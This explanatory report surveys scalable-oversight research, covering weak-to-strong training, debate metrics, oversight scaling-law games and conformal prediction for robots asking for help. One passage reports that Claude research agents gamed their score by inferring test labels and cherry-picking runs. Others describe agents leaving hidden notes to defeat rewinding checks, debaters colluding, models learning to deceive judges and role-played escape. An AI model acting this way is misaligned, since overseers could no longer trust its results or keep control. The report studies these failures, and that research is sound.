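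For longer computations, the verifier may have to consult an oracle, a source of answers whose workings it can't see, such as human judgement or a database. No efficient proof of this kind can work for every computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, therefore covers two special cases. In one, the oracle has a simple algebraic structure, which human judgement probably lacks. In the other, the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share ε of the oracle's answers would not change the result. According to *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), one of their protocols for robust computations needs a number of oracle questions proportional to 1/ε.

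### Rewinding the model

The verifier in those protocols still has to do much more work than the judge of a debate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by letting the verifier rewind the AI model, which an overseer cannot do to a person. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks something else, so the model has no memory of the first question.

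The prover first computes a full record of its work, including every answer it says the oracle gave. The record may have millions of entries, so the verifier reads only a few. If the prover could remember earlier questions, it could invent each entry to fit what the verifier had already seen. Before asking for each new entry, the verifier therefore resets the prover to the moment it fixed the record. The replies can't depend on one another, so they are as hard to manipulate as entries in a written document.

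The verifier then tests whether the recorded steps lead to the claimed result, using a code that spreads any false step across many places in the record. It also picks some recorded oracle answers at random and puts the same questions to the real oracle. If the computation is robust and the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. When ε is 0.31, 76 random checks have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing all the wrong ones, however many answers the record contains.

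Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The computation gave the classifier many different sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether most of them looked like a given digit. As the number of sets increased from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million), the median number of oracle questions stayed between 74 and 80. Computing the largest result directly took all 67 million. For that computation, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct evaluation, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

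This test didn't really need a prover, because anyone can estimate a majority by sampling about 76 sets of pixels, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. The protocol would be worthwhile for computations that process the answers further or use earlier answers to choose later questions, but they have not tested it on any. They also chose 50 images on which the majority was clear. They did not count the overhead of saving and restoring the model's state, which would be greater for a large language model.

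Many oversight questions are not robust. If an overseer asks whether any of an agent's 10,000 actions was harmful, a single changed judgement can reverse the answer. The protocol can then allow almost no errors, so the verifier would have to check nearly everything. The protocol is better suited to questions that depend on the overall balance of many judgements.

The guarantee also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. An agent with access to files or the internet could leave itself a note about the first question before the verifier restored its state. The message board in the Hugging Face attack shows that agents can create such storage for themselves.

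## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong training relies on the stronger model to learn the right rule from the overseer's verdicts even though some of them will be wrong, whereas debate and interactive proofs are meant to improve the verdicts themselves.

A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to tell whether code does what the user asked, even when no reviewer can. If so, the labels only need to show the model which of the skills it already has to use, and labels with some errors may be enough for that. Suppose a reviewer marks programs as secure or insecure and gets a quarter of them wrong. The model could learn to predict whether a program is secure, which fits three quarters of the labels, or whether this reviewer would call it secure, which fits all of them. The method works only if the model learns to predict whether the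 program is secure.

### The experiment and its measure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human overseer. The experiment has three training runs:

1. A small model, the weak supervisor, trains on correct labels and then labels new cases. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. A large model, the student, trains on the small model's labels. Its accuracy is the result.
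3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (result − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

If the weak score is 60, the result 72 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

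The PGR doesn't show how wide the gap between the weak score and the ceiling was. A weak score of 78, a result of 79.2 and a ceiling of 80 also give a PGR of 0.6, but a one-point error in measuring the result would change it by 0.5, compared with 0.05 in the first example.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. In almost every pairing, the student did better than its supervisor, but how much better depended heavily on the task.

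On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, covering topics such as ethics and common sense, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, the PGR could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and it fell as the student grew. When the third task, training a reward model on the comparisons that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, was tested, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

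They found a different improvement for each task. For the language questions, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. In a simple version, the student trains towards

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 40% chance of being secure and the student gives it 90%. With α = 0.5, the student trains towards 70% instead of 40%, so it can keep predicting that the program is secure. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, and it also reinforces the student's confident mistakes.

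In chess, it helped to have the smallest model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised an even larger one. For reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the human preferences, raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. None of these methods worked on all three tasks.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiment with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising a Llama model of 8 billion. Four of the 25 datasets were too easy to show a difference, but the student beat its supervisor on the other 21, which is good evidence that the basic effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. The confidence term helped on 16 of those 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough to be due to chance, and several other methods did no better than plain training. The confidence term had also made little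 difference at comparable model sizes in the original study, so this result doesn't contradict the large gain with GPT-4.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Training rewards the student for matching the labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data and plain training, the student should reproduce its supervisor exactly, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly shows, within its theoretical framework, that training on weak labels does not converge on the right answers however much data there is.

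Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 0.15, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

The students also agreed with their supervisors too often. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student gives the same answer on 75. At most 60 of those 75 answers can be correct, so the student has repeated at least 15 of the supervisor's mistakes. Surprisingly, larger students repeated fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

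How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Burns and colleagues gave students labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because the only pattern to learn was the right one. When the errors followed a rule that the student could easily reproduce, it hardly improved on its supervisor. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's label to each question, so the student could simply repeat it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

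A large language model may copy human errors more easily than a small model's errors. It was trained on a great deal of human writing and can often predict what a person will say, but it has had little training in predicting a small model's answers. Human errors can also follow a pattern. In the 2024 RLHF study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, raters approved wrong answers that came with convincing invented evidence, and a strong model could learn that such evidence earns approval. Experiments that use small models as supervisors may therefore make weak-to-strong training look more effective than it would be with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest checking this by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models.

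They also point out that the student may have already read human answers to similar questions. A model more capable than people would have no such examples for abilities that people lack. As a partial check, they had AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, label pictures for a newer model trained on unlabelled images. The newer model reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. The effect therefore doesn't require the student to have seen labelled answers before.

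In the reward-modelling test, Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the student predicted preferences but did not train a policy on its scores, so the test also doesn't show how well the student would withstand over-optimisation.

### Choosing supervisors and labels

When an organisation can choose between several supervisors, such as different experts and AI judges, the most accurate one is not always the best teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a student inherits only the errors it can represent. Suppose one supervisor has an average squared error of 10, of which the student can represent 8, and another has an error of 12, of which the student can represent 2. If the student can represent the right answers perfectly, its error will be 8 after learning from the first supervisor and 2 after learning from the second, less accurate one.

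A student can depart from its supervisor's labels without improving on the supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, in its regression setting, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the size of their disagreement. But Li and Cai give an example in which the student cannot fully represent the right answers, and the same labels and predictions are compatible with two different truths. The student's error is 3 points lower than the supervisor's under one and 1 point higher under the other. It is impossible to tell which is correct from any amount of unlabelled data, but a limited number of correct labels is enough. Li and Cai's proofs cover learners whose predictions change in proportion to the labels, which excludes the usual fine-tuning of a whole language model.

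In experiments with language models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that a strong model's gains from training on a weaker supervisor's labels depend on the two knowing different things. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) finds that plain training often leaves the strong model worse than its supervisors when the labelled cases differ from those the supervisors learned on. That could easily happen in oversight, where people would be labelling unfamiliar behaviour.

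Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels on which the supervisor was most confident, but this helped only when the labels were very poor. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label is right. The network learns on questions with known answers and then scores labels on other datasets of the same type. They ran eight tests on multiple-choice knowledge questions. In five, students trained on the labels with the highest scores did about as well as students trained on correct labels, and in one they did significantly better. The network worked less well when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, so it needs known answers to fairly similar problems.

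Figures from Uzunoğlu and colleagues also show that a high PGR can mislead, because a PGR alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the supervisor. In one test the supervisor scored 52.6%, and the ceiling for a student with 14 billion parameters was 87.0%. The student scored 79.4% before any training, which would already give a PGR of 0.78. Training on unfiltered labels raised its score to 86.0%, a PGR of 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student's score, and by that measure the same labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement.

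### Nine Claude agents as researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods of weak-to-strong training. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

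Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each in an isolated workspace without the correct labels. They could share findings on a forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning known methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents therefore made rapid progress at a modest price, but the comparison doesn't show that they were better researchers hour for hour.

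The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made the agents less effective, because it made them run full experiments before they had used small tests to check whether an idea was sound.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, combines the supervisor's label with the student's own opinion. It estimates from features of each case how reliable the supervisor is there. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being the better one, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time in such cases, the probability of A is

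(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61%

so the training label still favours A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability of A falls to about 21%, and the label favours B. Another method, which reached 0.93, rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

Both methods rely heavily on the strong model's judgement. That is reasonable if the model has only not learned how to show what it knows, but it would be risky if the model had reason to mislead its overseers. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that the models they start from are not deceptive.

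### Transfer and attempts to game the score

The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a PGR of 0.94 for the best method in judging mathematical answers and 0.47 in judging code. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code, because it relied on the student's judgements before training, which were much poorer for code.

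In a trial on Anthropic's production systems, the method improved Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. According to the summary, this was the most effective method, but according to the full report, it was the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the method with a PGR of 0.97 seems not to have been tried in production. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the model's own preferences being weak on the production data, which left the method little to correct the labels with. They tried only one simple way of eliciting those preferences.

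The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor and used the most common answer to each question, which was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs to find out which worked. Others inferred the correct test labels from changes in the score, or trained many versions with different random starting values and kept the one that scored highest by chance. The researchers had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after each fix. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified such entries.

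Unlimited access to the score makes 0.97 hard to interpret even without deliberate tricks. Suppose a method's PGR averages 0.5 and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 runs would score about 0.63 with no improvement in the method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents in effect used the test set for development. Limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. The agents did not develop the methods on the mathematics and code tasks, so the results there are better evidence for the methods than the 0.97.

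The code and data are public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by November 2026. A follow-up from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, instead used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce known faults, such as deception and flattery, in other models. It too relied on tests fixed in advance to decide whether a method worked, and such tests are available for faults that people already know how to measure. As EleutherAI points out, an overseer who trains a superhuman model on human labels would still need a more reliable source of correct answers to check whether the model had learned the right thing.

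## Testing oversight methods as the gap in ability grows

Oversight methods are meant for work that nobody can check, but testing any of them requires knowing the right answers, as researchers do when they measure weak-to-strong training. Researchers therefore create an artificial gap between overseer and system, for example by hiding information from the judge or recruiting people who don't know the subject, and hope that the results also apply to a real gap.

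### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight with a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts, who know less than the model, and experts, who know more. This arrangement is known as sandwiching. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result. In the medical example, people without medical training would decide which advice to accept, and doctors would then check how often they had been right.

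If the score is poor, the researchers change the oversight method and try again. Bowman and colleagues ultimately want a method that works on the first attempt, across many tasks and without correction from experts, because nobody will be able to provide the score once a system surpasses every expert.

They tried a simplified version of Cotra's design, which lets the non-experts retrain the model as well as chat with it. Their participants could only chat, and an answer key replaced the experts. Ten people each answered 100 multiple-choice questions. Five were tested on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and the other five on QuALITY, a reading test, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read a story of about 5,000 words.

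Working alone, four of the five people in each group got 57% right on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY. With the model's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did by itself and up to 36 points higher than they had alone. Bowman and colleagues left out the fifth person in each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model's best result. Sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, so the exclusion makes sense, but it leaves only four people per task. A score on 100 questions is also uncertain by roughly 7 to 10 points either way. The improvement over working alone is therefore much better established than the lead over the model.

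Stronger models have since made both tasks nearly useless for this purpose. Sandwiching needs a model that often makes mistakes an expert would not. By 2025, a small OpenAI model scored 78% on a harder version of MMLU in tests by Yin and colleagues, and a current model can read a 5,000-word story in seconds. Once a model gets nearly everything right, participants do best by accepting its answers without question, so a high score no longer shows that they supervised it. Researchers can move to harder questions, but fewer experts can answer them, and sandwiching stops working once the model is better than every expert.

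### Measuring whether a method rewards honesty

Accuracy can also be a misleading score. A judge who believes whatever answer the model chooses to defend will usually be right if the model is usually honest, even though the judge provides no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use this example to argue for a different measure. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right just as often.

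Their measure, the agent score difference, compares what a model earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one in a separate run. The two need not add up to 1. If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so the model gains nothing by being honest.

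As a baseline, suppose the judge would have given the true answer a 70% chance before hearing any argument. A model rewarded for agreeing with this unaided judge would score log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more for giving the true answer than for giving the false one. The honest model raised the judge's confidence in the true answer from 70% to 80%, but the lying model raised confidence in the false answer from 30% to 60%. Listening to the model therefore left the judge better informed when the model was honest, but weakened the model's incentive to be honest.

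Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found this pattern in a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The models arguing before it were stronger, and some had a calculator. Debate gave the largest score difference. Showing the judge a single argument, which represents ordinary RLHF, was no better than letting the judge decide alone. Consultancy, where the judge can question one adviser, was worse than both. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that conversation helps the adviser manipulate the judge. Bowman's participants also questioned a model by chat and did much better as a result, but nobody had told that model to defend wrong answers.

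The models that lied in this experiment were instructed to argue for the false answer. A model that lied without being instructed to might do it better or lie about different things, so the measure is realistic only to the extent that the two kinds of lying are similar.

### Do such scores only track general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that a better score on a safety test may only mean that the model is more capable. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general ability into a single score, then checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests matched their ranking on this score. For MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which test how well a chatbot satisfies people's preferences, the correlations were 78.7% and 62.1%. Pairs of ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the preference tests were hardly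 distinguishable from ability tests. A company could train a larger model, score higher on both kinds of test, and present this as progress on safety.

The objection applies to the agent score difference if researchers use it to rate an oversight method. Suppose a more capable judge, working alone, gives the true answer a 90% chance instead of 70%. The baseline score difference rises from 0.85 to about 2.2, even though the oversight method hasn't changed. A company that reported only the higher number would be doing what Ren and colleagues describe.

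Comparing methods with the same judge and the same models avoids most of this problem, and debate did better than consultancy in such a comparison. There is also some evidence, though thin, that the measure doesn't simply follow the ability of the supervised model. More persuasive models had higher score differences in debate and with single arguments, but consultancy showed no clear trend. These results come from one judge and five versions of the arguing models, far too few for the kind of analysis that Ren and colleagues ran on 26 models. A proper test would need many judges of different ability, with each judge's unaided score subtracted. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with ability doesn't make a test good.

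An oversight method should work better when the overseer is more capable, so some correlation between its performance and the overseer's ability is welcome. But the system being overseen may improve faster than the overseer.

### Rating overseers and the systems they watch

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to measure which side improves faster. They treat oversight as a game between a system that tries to get past its overseer and an overseer that tries to stop it. Many models play both parts against one another, and each model gets two Elo ratings for the game, one for each part. If the overseer's rating is G and the system's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

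1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a system rated 400 points higher leaves it with about 9%.

They then plot these ratings against the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they use as a measure of general ability. They expect the curve to be flat at first, then rise roughly in a straight line, then flatten again. Below some level a model can't play the game at all, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above some higher level there is nothing left to gain, because two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw. Engels and colleagues found this shape in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, although the weaker models did not fit it well. Chatbot Arena partly measures what people like, as its correlation of 62.1% with ability suggests, so some of the scatter may come from using it to measure ability.

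The upper plateau matters for human overseers because people will not become much more capable over the next few years, so their rating in a given game will stay about the same while AI systems improve. If the systems' rating levels off early, oversight could keep working however capable they become, but if it keeps rising, people will eventually lose almost every time.

The four main games were a social deduction game with one hidden opponent, a debate before a judge, a search for flaws that another model had hidden in a program, and a role-played attempt by an AI system to escape its developer's control. In the debate, the judge's rating rose with ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat, which is the most favourable pattern for oversight. The role-played escape showed the same trends. In the social deduction game, both ratings rose, but the overseers' rating rose faster. In the search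 for hidden flaws, the system's rating rose steeply while the overseer's barely rose.

That last result is less alarming than it looks, because more capable models were only more likely to produce altered programs that worked as the game required. They did not hide their flaws any better, so this part of the rating reflects programming ability more than skill at deception, much as Ren and colleagues would predict.

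### Chains of overseers

An overseer that can't supervise a much stronger system might be able to supervise a slightly stronger one. If that works, the slightly stronger system becomes the next overseer, and the process repeats up to the much stronger system. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling also depend on each trusted system being able to help people supervise its successor.

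Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. More steps make each gap smaller but add more opportunities to fail. In one of their examples, the target system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it in the game, and both sides improve at the same rate. Their formula then gives:

| Steps | System's lead at each step | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
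|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 points | 55% | 16% |
| 10 | −150 points | 70% | 3% |

Two steps are best here, but only slightly better than one. Adding more, smaller steps doesn't help, because this overseer would beat a system of its own general ability only 76% of the time. A long chain is reliable only if the overseer almost always beats a system of equal general ability.

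At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game, 10.0% in the search for hidden flaws and 9.4% in the role-played escape. The rates fall further for stronger systems. Engels and colleagues compare these rates with the standards for other dangerous technologies. One such standard is the American limit of one core-damage accident per reactor in 10,000 years, and all four rates fall far short of it.

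Debate's lead over the other games also overstates its advantage, because a judge who chose between the two sides at random would be right half the time. Favourable trends don't guarantee a high success rate either. In the escape game, the overseers improved with ability and the systems did not, yet the success rate was the lowest of all the games, so the overseers must have started far behind.

These percentages are calculated from fitted lines, and some go beyond the results the models achieved in play. In the search for hidden flaws, even the strongest systems got past the weakest overseers only about half the time. The much lower figure of 10.0% therefore presumably comes from extending the lines to models stronger than those tested. The calculation also assumes that a system that loses one game to its overseer can safely be trusted as the next overseer, but a loss shows only that the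 overseer caught that attempt, and the system might try again.

The games simplify both the model's side and the overseer's. Engels and colleagues point out that the hidden flaws are often obvious to people, that writing an escape plan is much easier than carrying it out, and that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Debate's flat line depends on each debater cancelling out the other's skill, so cooperation would undermine it. The models were also told to evade oversight but not trained to, whereas the model in Google DeepMind's 2026 study soon learned to deceive a fixed judge when trained against it. A real company can use several safeguards at once and investigate before it decides, while the overseer in a game has only the moves that the rules allow.

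The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing set-ups than for predicting failure rates. They give a reason to prefer set-ups in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the system does. The 9.4% figure is not an estimate of the chance of keeping control of a real system.

### Do AI companies use these methods?

According to Bodkin and colleagues, there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. They give no source, and whether the claim is true depends on what counts as such a protocol.

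Just beforehand, they quote the 2016 definition, which covers any effective use of limited human oversight in training. By that definition the claim is wrong, because companies train their main products with reward models. AI systems also check other AI systems in daily use. At Anthropic, for example, Claude checks every proposed code change. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that before late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models to monitor other models' written reasoning and to spot attempted misuse. Anthropic has also built agents that audit new models, though they have many limitations.

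The claim is more plausible for debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a plan in 2023 to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems on tasks too difficult for people, but the team responsible for it later disbanded. CriticGPT and Google DeepMind's debate training were research projects. The closest thing to a documented test in production is Anthropic's inconclusive trial of a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4.

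Constitutional AI is a borderline case of scalable oversight because the original method was designed to spare people from labelling answers, not to supervise answers they couldn't judge. Anthropic still guides Claude with a written constitution.

Companies publish little about how they train their current models, so the lack of a published account of a method is weak evidence that they don't use it. As a result, outsiders have almost no data on how debate or recursive reward modelling performs outside experiments.

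### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Irving, one of the inventors of debate as an oversight method, is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research nonprofit. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began with superalignment, the problem of aligning systems far more capable than people. He thinks neither current human institutions nor any that closely resemble them can solve it. Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed.

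*The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), argues that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected result if researchers build it with anything like today's understanding. Yudkowsky also fears that there will not be enough time to learn from mistakes, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. This would be a serious problem for every part of the sandwiching design except its final goal, because researchers improve their method by failing, getting a score from an expert and trying again. With a superhuman system, no expert could provide that score, and researchers could not try again after a bad enough failure.

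Irving is not confident in current methods either. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that he expects a crucial "phase shift" when models pass human intelligence. He and Yudkowsky would presumably agree that people haven't solved the problem yet, so their disagreement is about whether people can solve it.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one (Singh, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*). His colleague Jan Leike is more hopeful, because developers can adjust their safeguards a little with each new model. But he has also said that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since their models aren't really superhuman. Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few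 generations of models. However, he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

The low success rates that Engels and colleagues calculated support Yudkowsky's pessimism, as does the study in which models learned to mislead their raters through ordinary RLHF. Neither supports his stronger claim that the problem is out of reach, because Engels and colleagues tested models that had no special training as overseers, and the raters in the RLHF study had no AI help. Leike's point about gradual adjustment counts against Yudkowsky as long as each new model is only a little more capable than the last, but it would be much weaker if Irving is right about a phase shift.

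The best evidence for Irving's view is that debate training kept a weak judge useful in mathematics, and that debaters in Engels's experiments gained no advantage over the judge as they became more capable. But these experiments used problems with known answers. There are also proofs that an honest debater can win under certain conditions, but they require that debater to find, or at least respond to, the flaw in a long argument. Irving regards this as an open weakness. In an online discussion of debate, he wrote that oversight experiments so far have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the false step. Good results from such experiments would therefore be poor evidence that the problem is absent. He hopes for more experiments with human participants, and for sets of questions designed to produce obfuscated arguments.

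## Deciding when a machine should stop and ask

Once a machine is in use, an overseer may be able to prevent a harmful action if the machine stops and asks first. Amodei and colleagues noted that the machine then has to recognise which actions are risky and have something safe to do while it waits.

Software agents can often pause while they wait for an answer, but a feeding robot that asks a patient a question still has to handle the spoon safely. Designers can make waiting safer by keeping the machine in situations from which it can recover. For example, flying a drone high gives a person time to take over if something goes wrong. If the designers trust a fallback policy, they can limit the machine to actions that the fallback could still correct.

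Recognising risk is harder, partly because reviewers can disagree about what is risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 actions by coding agents, many chosen to be difficult. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Turan also tried stopping every action whose risk score, mostly given by a language model, exceeded a threshold. Any threshold low enough to stop every dangerous action also stopped almost every safe one.

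### When asking is worth the cost

Asking is worthwhile when

probability of harm × cost of harm × chance that the person prevents it > cost of asking

Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files. There is a 0.002 chance that somebody still needs them, replacing them would cost 5,000, and asking takes reviewer time worth 4. The expected harm of deleting them without asking is 0.002 × 5,000 = 10. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests prevents 9 of that on average, so asking is worthwhile. A reviewer who catches 30% prevents only 3, which is less than the cost of asking. Asking breaks even when the reviewer catches 40%.

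The expected harm is still 10 in the second case, so the agent shouldn't go ahead merely because this reviewer is a poor way to reduce it. A backup that cut the harm from a mistake from 5,000 to 500 would reduce the expected harm to 1, and even a perfect reviewer would then not be worth 4. Without a backup, the agent should delete the files without asking only if doing so is worth more than 10. If it asks the better reviewer, deletion has to be worth only about 5, which covers the 4 for asking and the remaining expected harm of 1.

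The rule resembles the one for deciding when a reward is worth requesting during learning, but here the answer is valuable because it can prevent harm. The rule also depends on a good estimate of the risk. If the agent put the probability of harm at 0.0002 instead of 0.002, it would not ask even a perfect reviewer. Language models can be confident and wrong, so their uncorrected estimates are a poor basis for the decision.

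### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person what to do next. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

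1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Before the robot goes into use, people mark the right option in 400 example situations. Each situation gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model came close to ruling it out.
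3. The developers sort the scores and pick a cut-off. For a target of 85%, the basic method uses the 341st lowest of the 400 scores.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 minus the cut-off.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.90, the robot goes ahead.

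The cut-off works because the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples. Its score is equally likely to be in any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. Whenever it is, the right option is on the list. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of examples they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the model's lowest confidence in any of the right steps, because one wrong step can spoil the whole task.

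None of this requires the model's confidence to be accurate, but a worse model has to ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, the robot still chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

### How often KnowNo asked

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. With a target of 75%, the robot completed the task in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. But it needed help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so somebody would have to be available almost all the time. An uncalibrated method that chose plans equally well asked on 72% of steps and in every trial.

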